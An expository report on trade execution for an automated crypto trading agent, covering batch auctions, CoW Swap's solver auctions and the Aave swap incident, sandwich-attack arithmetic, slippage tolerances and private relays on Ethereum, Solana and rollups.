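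| Rank | Most the buyer will pay | Least the seller will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 98 |
| 2 | 100 | 99 |
| 3 | 99 | 102 |

The market pairs the highest bid with the lowest offer, then the next highest with the next lowest, and stops when the bid is below the offer. That happens at the third pair, so only the first two trade. Both trade at one price between 99 and 100, because the second buyer would drop out above 100 and the second seller would drop out below 99. If the rule is to take the midpoint, that price is 99.50.

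In a continuous market, the result depends on the order in which traders arrive. Suppose the seller asking 98 comes first and the buyer at 99 takes the offer. The seller asking 99 comes next and trades with the buyer at 101. The buyer at 100 comes last and finds only the offer at 102. Two units still trade, but one goes to a buyer who values it at 99 instead of one who values it at 100, so the combined gain falls from 4 to 3. In the batch, the buyer at 100 gets a unit even if his order arrives last, and the buyer at 101 gains nothing by arriving first.

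A single price also prevents sandwich attacks within a batch. An attacker who buys and sells in the same batch does both at the same price, so he earns nothing. To profit, he would have to buy in one batch and sell in a later one, and risk the price falling in between.

Traders can still influence the price through their limits. If the buyer at 100 had bid 99.20, the midpoint would have dropped to 99.10, but he would have lost the trade to anyone who bid 99.30. A buyer who could see the other bids would know exactly how low he could bid and still get the trade, so it helps to keep the bids sealed until the auction closes.

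### The speed tax

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) proposed that stock exchanges replace continuous trading with sealed-bid auctions of this kind. They suggested one auction per second in their draft and one every tenth of a second in the version published in 2015.

They argue that continuous markets expose market makers to losses when public news arrives, because these markets process orders one at a time. When news changes a share's value, the market maker tries to cancel his outdated quotes while other firms try to trade on them. If nine rivals are exactly as fast as he is, he wins that race one time in ten. The winner knows nothing that the others don't. To cover his losses, the market maker widens the gap between his buying and selling prices, which raises costs for everyone who trades with him. Each firm also has to keep buying faster equipment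 to avoid losing more races, even though nobody gains when they all upgrade.

Batch auctions make a tiny speed advantage nearly worthless. If an auction runs every tenth of a second, a firm that is 100 microseconds faster than its rivals benefits only when news about a share arrives in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, which is 0.1% of the time. If several firms have time to react, they bid against one another in the same auction and push the price toward the share's new value.

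Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. They used the exchange's message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they could also see who lost. Ordinary market data show only completed trades and standing orders. They found about one race per minute for each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of 100 large British companies. The most common length was 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the races made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

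The average race was worth only about half the smallest price step. Together, though, the races amounted to a tax of roughly 0.5 basis points on all trading, or about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending them would reduce what traders pay to buy or sell immediately (the market's cost of liquidity) by 17%.

At 0.5 basis points, this tax would cost the hypothetical account from the first section $10 a month, compared with the $80 it loses to all its opponents. The account can't avoid the tax by randomizing orders or checking its news, because the prices everyone sees already include it.

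### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

From 2014, the Taiwan Stock Exchange filled orders in an auction about every five seconds. It had already shortened the interval several times since 2010, according to *Call auction frequency and market quality* (2018). On March 23, 2020, it switched to continuous trading, the opposite of the change Budish and colleagues recommend. Until then, it had been the only major market to run such auctions throughout regular trading, the exchange told the Taipei Times (2020).

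*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, March 2021 version) supports the case for batching. It found that after the switch to continuous trading, market makers lost more to traders who knew more or reacted sooner, an effect known as adverse selection. Trading costs rose as a result, and displayed liquidity, the amount on offer at posted prices, fell.

In the more cautious November version, Indriawan and colleagues still found a substantial rise in adverse selection, but reductions in other trading costs partly offset it. Trading volume also rose, which they attribute mainly to races like those measured in London.

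Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares Taiwan with Hong Kong to account for the pandemic, and finds that continuous trading brought narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, more liquidity, more stable prices and higher volume. Citadel Securities has a commercial interest in continuous trading because it is a large, high-speed market maker, though its result could still be right.

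The two studies disagree less than they seem to about what changed. Suppose an average trade costs 10 basis points, of which 4 cover adverse selection (the market maker's losses to better-informed or faster traders) and 6 cover the market maker's other costs and profit. If adverse selection rises to 7, the total rises to 11 when the other part falls to 4, but drops to 9 when it falls to 2.

The price gap can also narrow while the number of shares on offer falls. An agent buying $2,000 of stock would then pay less than before, but a fund buying $2 million would quickly use up the shares at the best price and might pay more.

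The timing makes either conclusion hard to trust. The exchange switched in the middle of a sell-off that had wiped out $340 billion of market value in two weeks. Market makers widen their quotes in a panic and narrow them afterward, so the result of a before-and-after comparison depends heavily on the dates chosen. Comparing Taiwan with Hong Kong solves this problem only if the pandemic affected trading costs equally in both places.

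Taiwan's auctions were also much slower than the ones Budish and colleagues proposed. The Trade, a trade publication, gives their length as 5 to 5.2 seconds, about 50 times the proposed interval. Some of traders' gains from the switch may have come from no longer waiting five seconds, a delay that auctions every tenth of a second would almost eliminate.

The rise in adverse selection is fairly convincing because the theory predicts it, but the effect on total trading costs remains unsettled. Higher volume is weak evidence that investors benefited, because races also create volume.

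Longer intervals may have other benefits. Jagannathan, a finance professor at Northwestern University, finds that auctions held once a minute would make stock price crashes much less severe. He also observes that frequent batch auctions haven't caught on and calls for market experiments to find out why. An agent that trades American stocks can still use the auctions that open and close the trading day, but it may have to wait hours for the next one.

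### How CoW Swap fills an order

An agent that trades blockchain tokens can use batch auctions all day. CoW Swap is an exchange built on a system called CoW Protocol, and "CoW" stands for "coincidence of wants." An order goes through five steps:

1. The agent signs an order that names the tokens, the worst price it will accept and an expiry time. Signing doesn't send a blockchain transaction, so the order doesn't enter the public mempool.
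2. CoW Protocol shows the open orders to solvers, the firms and programs that compete to fill them.
3. Each solver looks for the best way to fill the orders. It can match opposite orders, trade with other exchanges or sell tokens it already owns. *Hybrid Genetic Algorithm for Optimal User Order Routing* (2025) gives the usual time limit as two seconds or less.
4. The solver that offers users the most wins and sends the transaction. Since May 2025, several solvers can win different parts of the same auction.
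5. The agent receives its limit price or better. If no solver can meet the limit before the order expires, the agent keeps its tokens.

The survey *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) considers this a good arrangement for agents because it separates deciding what to buy from getting a good price. A language model that is reasonably good at judging news doesn't also have to plan a route through a dozen exchanges.

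Matching a buy order directly with a sell order saves both traders money. Most blockchain exchanges trade from pools, which hold two tokens and set the price by formula. Suppose the fair price of ether, Ethereum's currency, is $2,000 and a pool charges a 0.3% fee. Someone buying one ether from the pool pays $2,006, and someone selling one receives $1,994. If a solver matches the two directly at $2,000, each saves $6.

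This rarely happens. *RediSwap* (2024), which proposes a competing design, analyzes 663,831 CoW Swap orders from September 2023 to August 2024. About 77% of batches contained only one order, and another 17.6% contained two, not necessarily in opposite directions. For most users, then, CoW Swap was an auction among solvers for the right to fill a single order, and having one price for the whole batch made little difference. An agent's protection comes mostly from its limit price, competition among solvers, and keeping its order out of the public mempool.

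### Prices, fees and sandwich attacks

CoW Swap orders seem to suffer almost no sandwich attacks. *Quantifying Sub-Optimality in Routing for Automated Market Makers* (Xi and Moallemi, 2026) examined trades between ether and USDC, a token worth one dollar, from March 2024 to July 2025. It counted a trade as sandwiched if the same party traded in opposite directions immediately before and after it in the same block. The table compares CoW Swap with other services that route trades through the four pools studied, all on the exchange Uniswap.

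| Service | Share of trades sandwiched | Share of dollar volume sandwiched |
|---|---|---|
| All trades | 0.31% | 1.12% |
| Uniswap's Universal Router | 0.22% | 6.12% |
| 1inch v4 | 1.56% | 7.93% |
| 1inch v5 | 0.05% | 0.68% |
| Odos v2 | 3.54% | 6.34% |
| CoW Swap | 0.002% | 0.005% |

The CoW Swap figure is one trade out of about 42,900. The rate for all trades would imply about 130. The average CoW Swap trade was about $23,500, compared with $7,400 for the Universal Router, so smaller orders don't explain the difference. Moallemi advises Uniswap Labs, so a result that favors a competitor is unlikely to reflect his commercial interests.

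Among trades that were not sandwiched, the median CoW Swap trade also came closest to the best available route. But the sample includes only trades that passed through the four Uniswap pools, so it leaves out orders that solvers filled entirely elsewhere.

*Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes* (Yuminaga, Chen and Sui, 2025) compared three solver-based exchanges with Uniswap, using trades from August 2023 to February 2024. For each completed trade, it simulated what the user would have received from a single Uniswap pool after fees. For ether and USDC, only CoW Swap consistently beat Uniswap's newer type of pool, and it did so by more than 20 basis points on large trades. Results for small trades varied widely. For PEPE, a joke token with most of its liquidity in one older pool, solvers improved little on that pool. A single pool is also an easy benchmark to beat, since an agent could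 use a service that splits its order among several.

Both comparisons predate CoW Swap's current fees. Zhang (2026), in *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges*, reports that in December 2025 the exchange introduced a fee of about 2 basis points of the amount traded. In February 2026 it cut the fee to 0.3 basis points for pairs of closely related tokens, such as two dollar stablecoins.

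A fee of 2 basis points on $200,000 of monthly trading is $40. The average trade in Xi and Moallemi's sample fell 2.02 basis points short of the best possible route, so even perfect routing would have saved barely more than the fee. But most trades lost very little and a few lost a great deal, so the fee is something like an insurance premium.

For a small account, that insurance may cost more than it saves. The sandwiched trades on the Universal Router averaged about $163,000, so attackers preferred large ones. Suppose an agent trading $2,000 at a time faces the service's ordinary risk of 0.22% per trade and loses 50 basis points when an attack succeeds. Its average loss is about 0.1 basis points, far below the 2-basis-point fee. The agent might still gain from better routing, because small trades lost a larger percentage to bad routes. Less heavily traded tokens may also carry a higher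 risk of attack.

The fee can be much higher through another company's website. The lending service Aave charged 25 basis points for swaps that it sent to CoW Swap, according to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026). Suppose CoW Swap cuts the invented account's exploitation losses from 4 basis points to 1. The account would then earn $10 a month with the 2-point fee, the same as with the paid package in the first section, but lose $450 a month with a 25-point fee.

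### Dependence on a few solvers

If only one solver can fill an order well, it has little reason to offer much more than the agent's limit price. CoW Swap has more competition among solvers than its rivals do. Yuminaga and colleagues report that, in the period up to February 2025, its largest solver handled 25% of volume and the next five handled about 10% each. Two solvers handled more than 90% of volume on UniswapX, Uniswap's solver-based exchange.

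The December 2025 reform changed who won CoW Swap's auctions. It replaced the fixed cap on a solver's reward with one that depends on the fees the winning solution brings in. A fee of 2 basis points yields $200 on a $1 million order but only 20 cents on a $1,000 order, so large orders became more attractive to solvers that could fill them cheaply from their own holdings.

Zhang tracked solvers' shares of trading for 395 days spanning the change. The largest solver's average share rose from 29.6% to 39.5%. Concentration, measured as the sum of the squares of all solvers' shares, rose from 0.176 to 0.241, which is equivalent to going from nearly six equal-sized solvers to about four. The number of active solvers stayed at about 22.

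The estimated overall increase in concentration nearly disappears when Zhang excludes one solver, Rizzolver. The pattern by order size is more reliable because it remains without Rizzolver. Concentration rose most for orders above $100,000 and fell for those below $10,000. A small agent may therefore have more solvers competing for its orders than before, provided the smaller rewards still make those orders worth filling.

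Zhang found no change in the prices users received, but the test could reliably detect only changes of about 7 basis points or more. The invented account has a gross edge of 10 basis points, so a change too small for the test to detect reliably could still eliminate its profit.

### A $50 million order that bought $36,000 of tokens

On March 12, 2026, a user of Aave's website exchanged $50.4 million for about $36,000 worth of the AAVE token through CoW Swap. Aave and CoW Swap both published reports on the loss, and The Block found that they agree on the basic facts.

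The order was so large for this pair of tokens that even the best quotes from solvers would have returned only $5 million to $6 million worth of AAVE. CoW Swap rejected the better quotes because it checked them against an outdated limit on computation. The only quote that passed was for about 329 AAVE, and it set the order's limit price. The website warned of a 99.9% price impact, and the user ticked a box to accept it.

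One solver then offered a better route and won the auction twice in a row, but never sent the transaction. After that it stopped bidding, which left a much worse offer from another solver. CoW Swap said its auction had no mechanism to detect this pattern.

Coin Metrics' *A $50M DEX Swap With a $36K Outcome* traces the trade on the blockchain. The winning solver exchanged the user's dollars for about $38 million worth of ether, then sent all of it into a pool with about $73,000 of liquidity. The user received 331 AAVE. A trading bot then sold AAVE into the same pool at the extremely inflated price. It kept about $10 million and paid the builder of the block $27 million to $34 million, though reports differ on the amount.

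The bot probably traded only after the user, because Coin Metrics says it bought and sold within a single transaction. Reports described its trades as a sandwich attack, but that requires one transaction before the user's and another after it. Without the bot, the user would still have received 331 AAVE for $50.4 million.

The user's slippage tolerance didn't help either. A slippage tolerance limits how much worse the final price can be than the quote, so it doesn't protect against a terrible quote. Aave engineer Martin Grabina wrote in a post quoted in DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson* that the tolerance was 1.21%. The order filled 0.7% better than the accepted terms, which he took as proof that the auction had performed as designed.

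An agent should therefore calculate its limit from a price that doesn't come from the quote. AAVE was trading at about $118 before the swap, so $50.4 million would have bought about 427,000 tokens at that price. With a tolerance of 1%, the limit would have been about 423,000 tokens. No solver could have met it, so the order would have expired and the user would have kept the $50.4 million.

After the incident, CoW Swap corrected the outdated limit, and Aave began to block swaps with a price impact above 25% unless the user turns off the protection. That threshold prevents only the largest losses, and a trading agent with an edge of 10 basis points needs a limit hundreds of times tighter. A confirmation box also gives little protection when the agent's language model can tick it.

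### Delay and unfilled orders

In the invented account, a batch auction costs 2 basis points and cuts losses to opponents from 4 points to 1, so it is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than the 1 point gained. If the auction adds 15 seconds and the edge of 10 points halves every three hours, the delay costs about 0.01 points. If the edge halves every minute, the delay costs 1.6 points and the agent does better without the auction. The two choices are equally good when the edge halves about every 100 seconds.

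An agent that sends its own transaction has to plan the trade with old information. Xi and Moallemi calculated that planning a route with data from one block earlier, about 12 seconds on Ethereum, costs 1.3 to 1.8 basis points on average. CoW Swap's results seemed less sensitive to this delay than those of some competitors, so letting solvers plan the route may save part of that cost.

In a batch auction, an arbitrageur who earns money by reacting a few milliseconds before everyone else would have almost no edge. An agent that needs several seconds to query a language model couldn't win those races anyway, so it gives up very little by trading in batches. But a short batch doesn't remove a lead of a minute or more. An agent that read the president's tariff announcement on April 9, 2025, a minute before others could still have bought in an earlier batch.

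Unfilled orders can cost more than delay. The CoW Swap measurements cover only completed trades, so they leave out the cost of expired orders. A buy order is most likely to expire when the price rises above its limit, which is also when the agent was right to expect a rise. Suppose the invented account sends 100 orders of $2,000 each and 10 expire. If those 10 would have earned 40 basis points each, the agent gives up $80 of gross profit and saves only $10 in ordinary trading costs. The net loss of $70 is nearly as much as opponents were taking from it. A looser limit would fill more of these orders but also let a solver charge more when there is little competition.

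CoW Swap also trades only blockchain tokens, so it can't help an agent that buys ordinary shares through a broker. Even for tokens, solvers can use only the liquidity that exists, as the Aave order showed.

### When the agent is wrong about value

A batch auction gives everyone the same price, but that price can be far from what the asset is worth. In the six-order example, suppose the company has lost a lawsuit and the share is worth 90, but the two highest bidders haven't heard. They still buy at 99.50, and each loses 9.50. The auction protects them from faster traders and sandwich attacks, but not from losses caused by missing the news.

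Batching can make a shared mistake more expensive. Suppose a fake report leads all three buyers to raise their bids to 105. All three units then trade, and the single price must be at least 102 because the third seller won't accept less, so the buyers pay at least 306 in total. In a continuous market with the same offers already posted, they would have bought the units at 98, 99 and 102, for a total of 299. The seller asking 98 could have planted the report, and the batch would pay him at least 102.

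A short batch doesn't leave enough time to check the news either. The false tariff report of April 2025 circulated widely for 20 minutes before CNBC reported the denial, and a market with Taiwan's five-second batches would have run about 240 auctions in that time.

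## Private relays on Ethereum and Solana

CoW Swap keeps an order out of the public mempool by leaving the whole trade to solvers. An agent that wants to choose its own pool and send its own transaction can use a private relay instead. Most Ethereum traders now use a private channel. According to *No Place to Hide*, the share of token swaps that went through the public mempool fell from 60% in mid-2023 to less than 20% by mid-2026. But some firms still have to see a private trade before it is final, and attackers sometimes get access to it.

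### A sandwich attack step by step

Many blockchain exchanges use constant-product pools, which set the price so that the product of the two token amounts stays the same. If a pool holds 1,000 ether and 3,000,000 USDC, one ether costs about $3,000, ignoring fees.

Suppose an agent wants to buy ether with 30,000 USDC from a pool that holds 3,000,000 USDC and 1,000 ether. The trade would raise the pool's USDC balance to 3,030,000. To keep the product of the two balances constant, its ether balance would fall to 990.10, so the agent would receive 9.90 ether. With a slippage tolerance of 1%, the agent accepts as little as 9.80. An attacker who sees the pending order buys ether before the agent does and sells it afterward.

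| Step | USDC in the pool | Ether in the pool | What the trader pays and gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3,000,000 | 1,000.00 | |
| Attacker buys | 3,015,189 | 994.96 | 15,189 USDC for 5.04 ether |
| Agent buys | 3,045,189 | 985.16 | 30,000 USDC for 9.80 ether |
| Attacker sells | 3,029,697 | 990.20 | 5.04 ether for 15,492 USDC |

The attacker gains $303, and the agent gets 0.10 ether (about $300) less than the quote. If the attacker spent more than about 15,200 USDC on his first purchase, the agent would receive less than its minimum and its trade would fail.

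If the pool charges 0.3% per trade, the attacker's gain falls to about $210, before he pays for his place in the block. Fees make attacks on small trades unprofitable because the attacker pays the fee twice, while his profit on each dollar depends on how far the victim's purchase moves the price. In this pool, an attack makes money only if the victim spends more than about 0.3% of the pool's USDC, or $9,000. An attacker who used up the 1% tolerance on a $2,000 purchase would lose about $70. In a pool a tenth as large, the threshold drops to $900, and the same $2,000 purchase becomes worth attacking. An agent with a small account is therefore most exposed when it buys thinly traded tokens.

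### What a tighter tolerance does

An agent can limit the damage without a relay by setting a lower slippage tolerance. In the same pool, again without fees, the attacker's gain is roughly the tolerance multiplied by the trade size.

| Slippage tolerance | Attacker's largest first purchase | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,509 | $30 |
| 0.5% | $7,566 | $152 |
| 1% | $15,189 | $303 |
| 3% | $46,267 | $909 |

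Pool fees of 0.1% reduce the attacker's $30 gain to about $21. If his two transactions cost $25 to place, he has no reason to attack.

A trader who sets no limit, or a very loose one, can lose almost the whole trade. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a trader who exchanged 220,000 USDC for USDT, another dollar token, in March 2025 and received only about 5,000 USDT because of a sandwich attack. If the trader had demanded at least 217,800 USDT, 1% below face value, the transaction would have failed instead.

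But a tight tolerance also blocks trades that nobody is attacking. Suppose ether's price typically moves 0.04% in the 12 seconds between Ethereum blocks. With a tolerance of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of purchases would fail because of that movement, but with a tolerance of 0.05%, about 11% would. Like expired orders on CoW Swap, the failed purchases are often the ones that would have made money. The sender also pays a fee for a failed transaction sent through the public mempool, as *The Viability of Blockchain Markets under Discrete Clearing and Paid Priority* (2026) points out.

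The best slippage tolerance therefore depends on the trade. A $2,000 purchase in a deep pool can safely have a looser limit than a $30,000 purchase, because pool fees already make the smaller purchase a poor target. *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (2022) works out how traders can protect themselves by adjusting their tolerance to each trade, and *Sandwiched and Silent* credits it with showing that this reduces losses significantly.

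### What a private relay hides

A sandwich attacker needs to know which pool the victim will use, in which direction, how much the victim will trade and roughly how much slippage he will accept. In the public mempool, all of this is visible before the trade happens. With a private relay, the transaction takes a different route:

1. The agent signs the transaction and sends it to the relay's internet address instead of an ordinary Ethereum node.
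2. The relay forwards it to one or more builders, the specialized firms that assemble blocks.
3. The builders bid for the right to have their block used, and the validator whose turn it is to propose a block picks the highest bid.
4. The public sees the trade only when the validator publishes the block, which is too late to buy ahead of it.

The best-known relay is Flashbots Protect, run by Flashbots, which develops much of Ethereum's block-building infrastructure. According to Flashbots' *Quick Start*, users pay nothing for a transaction that fails. An agent can therefore set a tighter slippage tolerance than it could afford in the public mempool, although it still misses the trade when the price moves too far.

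The builders receive the transaction in readable form. A private relay doesn't stop them from attacking it or passing it on, so the agent has to trust them not to.

### How order-flow auctions return money

A large trade can move a pool's price away from the price in other markets, and another trader can profit from the difference. After the agent's 30,000 USDC purchase, if nobody attacks it, the pool's price is about $3,060 per ether. If ether still trades at $3,000 in other markets, a trader can buy 9.90 ether there for about $29,700 and sell it to the pool for $30,000, a gain of $297 before fees. Traders call this back-running, and it doesn't harm the agent because the agent's purchase is already complete.

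An order-flow auction sells the right to trade immediately after the user. *Private MEV Protection RPCs* (Vinyas and Janicot, 2025) describes auctions in which the user commonly receives 90% of the winning bid and the builder receives the rest. If competition raised the bid to the full $297, the agent would get $267 back.

The bidders, known as searchers, need some information about the trade to know what it is worth. That information could also help a sandwich attacker, and the main Ethereum services limit it in different ways.

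| Service | What searchers see | Who can bid |
|---|---|---|
| MEV-Share, the auction behind Flashbots Protect | Selected details, which the user can adjust | Anyone |
| MEV Blocker | Trade details without the slippage tolerance, mixed with fake transactions | Anyone or a selected group, depending on the setting |
| Blink and Merkle, which merged in 2026 | The full transaction | Approved searchers |

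MEV Blocker's fake transactions make an attack risky, because an attacker who buys ahead of one is left with unwanted tokens and no victim to push up their price. MEV Blocker also removes the user's signature, so searchers can't submit the trade themselves. Blink and Merkle rely on choosing trustworthy searchers. All of these auctions reject bids that would front-run or sandwich the user, however much the searcher offers.

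Users can also give up some of the refund for speed. Flashbots' *settings guide* describes a fast mode in which the relay sends the trade to all registered builders, and validators get a larger share of the refund. Searchers whose programs run inside secure hardware meant to keep the data from leaking can also see the full trade, without its signature.

### Three years of attacks on protected trades

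In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues searched six blockchains for sandwich attacks on protected trades between July 2023 and June 2026. They looked for traders who bought before someone else's purchase and resold nearly the same amount after it, or did the reverse around a sale. To exclude ordinary rapid trading, they counted a bot only if it had made at least 100 sandwiches, at least 60% of them made money before fees, and sandwiches made up at least a quarter of its trading.

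| Blockchain | Who or what protects the trade | Sandwiches | Bots | Profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | Validators due to produce the next blocks | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345.2 million |
| Tron | A rule that transactions go in order of arrival | 38,567 | 12 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | Relays, builders and, in auctions, searchers | 30,607 | 7 | $254,566 |
| Base | One operator that orders all transactions | 1,889 | 4 | $2,416 |
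| Arbitrum | One operator that orders all transactions | 0 | 0 | |
| Monad | Validators due to produce the next blocks | 0 | 0 | |

The zeros mean that no bot passed all the tests, so occasional attacks may still have happened. Monad also launched only in November 2025. Its design resembles Solana's, and Arbitrum's resembles Base's, so better protection may not explain why attackers ignored Monad and Arbitrum.

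On Ethereum, attacks on public trades were far more common, with 195 bots making 1.79 million over the same three years. These bots usually placed their trades directly before and after the victim's. In attacks on private trades, the typical gap was 58 transactions before the victim's trade and 131 after, and almost half of the attacks spread over more than one block. About 8% of the attacks on private trades lost money even before fees, compared with 1% of those on public trades. The attackers seem to have known that a private trade was coming without knowing exactly where it would land. Similar code and shared deployment records suggest that a single operator ran all seven bots, which earned about $8 per attack after fees.

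Private trades can also become public by chance, and a relay can't prevent this. Ethereum validators occasionally publish a block that doesn't become part of the final chain, and anyone can then read the private trades in it before they go into another block. Heimbach and colleagues found 56,730 private swaps exposed this way, and attackers sandwiched 2,875 of them, or 5%.

### Where private Ethereum trades may have leaked

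Heimbach and colleagues found no builder with clearly more attacks in its blocks than its share of all blocks would predict. They had reason to suspect builders, who see every private trade they receive. After ruling out a clear pattern there, they examined the auctions.

They found 63% of the victims in the records of at least one order-flow auction, and more than half of those in the records of several. A wallet may send the same trade to several services to improve its chances of being included quickly. Each service may reveal only part of the trade, but a searcher who watches two of them can learn more than either was meant to show. If an auction gives approved searchers the full trade, a single dishonest searcher can exploit it.

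The evidence for either route is circumstantial. A match in an auction's records shows that its searchers could have seen the trade, but the attacker may have learned about it elsewhere. Heimbach and colleagues say this about Blink, whose data start only in August 2025. Another 37% of victims match no auction record, perhaps because the records are incomplete. Some trades may also have fallen between an attacker's purchase and sale by chance.

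Many of these victims had little to gain from an auction. Among 31,259 victims whose trade was in the same block as the attacker's first one, Heimbach and colleagues ruled out a profitable back-run for 62%, usually because one of the two tokens traded in no other pool. Only 1.5% had a direct back-run that would have been profitable after transaction costs, although the researchers didn't test longer routes through several pools. An agent that buys a token with a single pool should use a relay that shares nothing with searchers, because sharing the trade would add risk for a refund the agent is unlikely to get.

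### Solana's changing weak points

Solana has no public mempool, and users' transactions go straight to the validators that will produce the next blocks. The transactions stay private only if those validators, and everyone who handles the transactions earlier, keep them secret.

Until March 2024, the company Jito ran a service that received transactions for some validators and held them for up to a fifth of a second while searchers looked at them. Attacks exceeded 100,000 a day shortly before Jito closed the service, and half of those attacks were in blocks from validators with more than their share of attacks. After the closure, attacks fell to about 28,000 a day. In June 2024, the Solana Foundation withdrew support from validators it suspected of helping attackers, but attacks averaged 46,000 a day from then until February 2025. Two large staking pools took similar steps in February and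 October 2025.

By the last eight months of the data, validators with an unusually high share of attacks accounted for only 2% of all attacks. There were still about 20,000 attacks a day, but 96% spanned several blocks, compared with less than half in the Jito period. Heimbach and colleagues conclude that removing one weak point shifted the attacks to another.

The strongest remaining pattern was in the trading applications people used. From the second quarter of 2025, users of one application, Axiom, made up at least 37% of victims each quarter, more than 13 times their share of swaps. The typical ratio falls to about 8 if the count includes only attacks with a single victim. This doesn't prove that Axiom leaked anything, because its users may trade more obscure tokens in thin pools, where attacks are most profitable.

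Of the Axiom users' trades that attackers sandwiched, 98.5% carried a protective flag that Axiom had added. The flag prevents front-running only inside a Jito bundle, a group of transactions that a validator processes together, and most of the attacks showed no sign of using one. An owner who turns on a trading application's protection against MEV (maximal extractable value, the profit available from controlling transaction order) should therefore check which routes it covers.

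### Automated traders as victims on Base

Most of the attacks on Base targeted trading patterns regular enough to predict. In early 2025, three wallets took turns spending similar amounts of ether on a new token about every two minutes, more than 230 times in all. One bot bought a block or two ahead of them and sold a block or two later, without needing to see any pending transaction.

In 2026, attackers sandwiched 284 purchases by eight wallets that traded the same token every five or six blocks and had no slippage protection because their minimum output was set to zero. A private relay would not have helped if the attackers predicted these purchases. Irregular timing would have made the purchases harder to predict, and a nonzero minimum output would have limited the loss on each trade.

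### Comparing public and private trades

*Sandwiched and Silent* allows a rough comparison of the risks on Ethereum. Mancino and Rezzoli classified transactions from November and December 2024 by whether anyone had seen them in the public mempool, then confirmed sandwich attacks by matching the attacker's two trades.

| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps, including attacked ones | about 8.8 million | about 3.7 million |
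| Confirmed victims | 3,126 | 123,030 |
| Share attacked | 0.04% | 3.4% |

The rate for public swaps was about 95 times as high, but the two groups contain different traders. Private swaps include many by professional traders and bots, who may trade in ways that are hard to attack anyway. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much moving a trade to a private relay would cut its risk. A fair test would randomly assign comparable trades to the two routes, which Mancino and Rezzoli didn't do.

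The private count is also uncertain. The labeling service had marked 19,813 private transactions as sandwich victims before Mancino and Rezzoli applied their checks. Using the original labels for both groups would raise the private rate to 0.23% and reduce the ratio to about 17. Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer private attacks in the same period. They attribute part of the difference to gaps in the mempool records that made some public trades look private, which would make the count of 3,126 too high. Mancino and Rezzoli, however, consider their figure a lower bound.

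The typical victim using a private relay lost $27, and the largest loss was $2,745. These are small amounts for a trader who makes large swaps, but $27 would be 135 basis points of a $2,000 trade. One bot carried out about 65% of the attacks.

Within 60 days of their first public sandwich attack, 37% of victims had used private routing for the first time, rising to 54% by the seventh attack. An agent could use a private relay from its first trade instead of waiting until it is attacked.

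### Little sandwiching on rollups

An agent can also trade on a rollup, a separate network that processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum. Most rollups have a single operator that orders transactions and keeps pending ones private. Gogol and colleagues studied five rollups (Arbitrum, Base, Optimism, Unichain and ZKsync) from January to September 2025 and found no meaningful sandwiching.

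An initial search found 54,527 sequences of trades that looked like sandwiches, 93% of them on Base. More than 95% of the sequences failed checks for whether they made sense as attacks. An attacker's purchase and sale should be about the same size, but here they often weren't, and their sizes had little to do with the victim's trade. After fees, the typical sequence lost between $0.44 and $2.23, depending on the rollup.

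Attackers on Ethereum can pay to have their two trades placed before and after the victim's as a package, but on these rollups they have to guess the timing and the fee. Under assumptions typical of rollups, Gogol and colleagues estimate that an attacker's trades would land in the right order only 5% to 20% of the time.

Their profit estimates are less convincing. For the 30,000 USDC purchase above, ignoring fees, their formula gives the attacker a profit of $75, while the exact calculation gives $303. The formula also predicts a loss for someone who buys and immediately sells back with no victim in between, although in a pool without fees that trader would break even. The real threshold for a profitable attack is therefore probably lower than they suggest.

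*No Place to Hide* supports Gogol and colleagues' main conclusion with a different method. It found no persistent attackers on Arbitrum, and those on Base earned only $3,031 before fees in three years. The bot that predicted purchases on Base in early 2025 made $206 before fees. It was active during the period Gogol and colleagues studied, but they searched only within single blocks, and its attacks spread over several.

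Gogol and colleagues attribute this safety to private queues and modest trade sizes, and they warn that sandwiching could return if rollups open those queues or attract larger trades. Order-flow auctions on Base and Arbitrum already show pending trades to searchers who would otherwise never see them.

### Delay, failed trades and refunds

The relays in this section generally don't charge users a separate fee. Their drawbacks are slower inclusion, missed trades and refunds that go to someone else. Vinyas and Janicot compared four relays by sending the same 273 transactions through each between December 2024 and January 2025. Of these transactions, 120 were swaps and most of the rest were simple transfers.

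| Relay | Average wait, in blocks | Success rate | Swap price compared with MEV Blocker | Average refund per swap, in ether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEV Blocker | 1.34 | 85% | | 0.0035 |
| Flashbots Protect | 1.49 | 84% | 21 basis points worse | 0.0009 |
| Blink | 1.56 | 84% | 9 basis points worse | 0 |
| Merkle | 1.86 | 70% | 9 basis points worse | 0 |

Both researchers work for CoW DAO, the organization behind MEV Blocker, which performed best. Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Elsewhere, the success rates are above 90% for the first three relays and 74% for Merkle, and the refund from Flashbots is 0.0016 ether. Blink and Merkle pay refunds only to users who register for an access key, so the zeros don't apply to everyone.

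The price differences would be very large for an agent with an edge of 10 basis points, but they are weak evidence. Only the Flashbots gap was statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. The method may also have favored the fastest relay, because when four identical purchases go to the same pool at once, the first raises the price for the other three.

**Delay.** The average wait was 16 to 22 seconds, including at least one 12-second block that is unavoidable on any route. If the relay caused all of the remaining 4 to 10 seconds, an edge of 10 basis points that halves every minute would shrink by 0.5 to 1.1 basis points. The test didn't include the public mempool, so it can't show how much delay the relays added.

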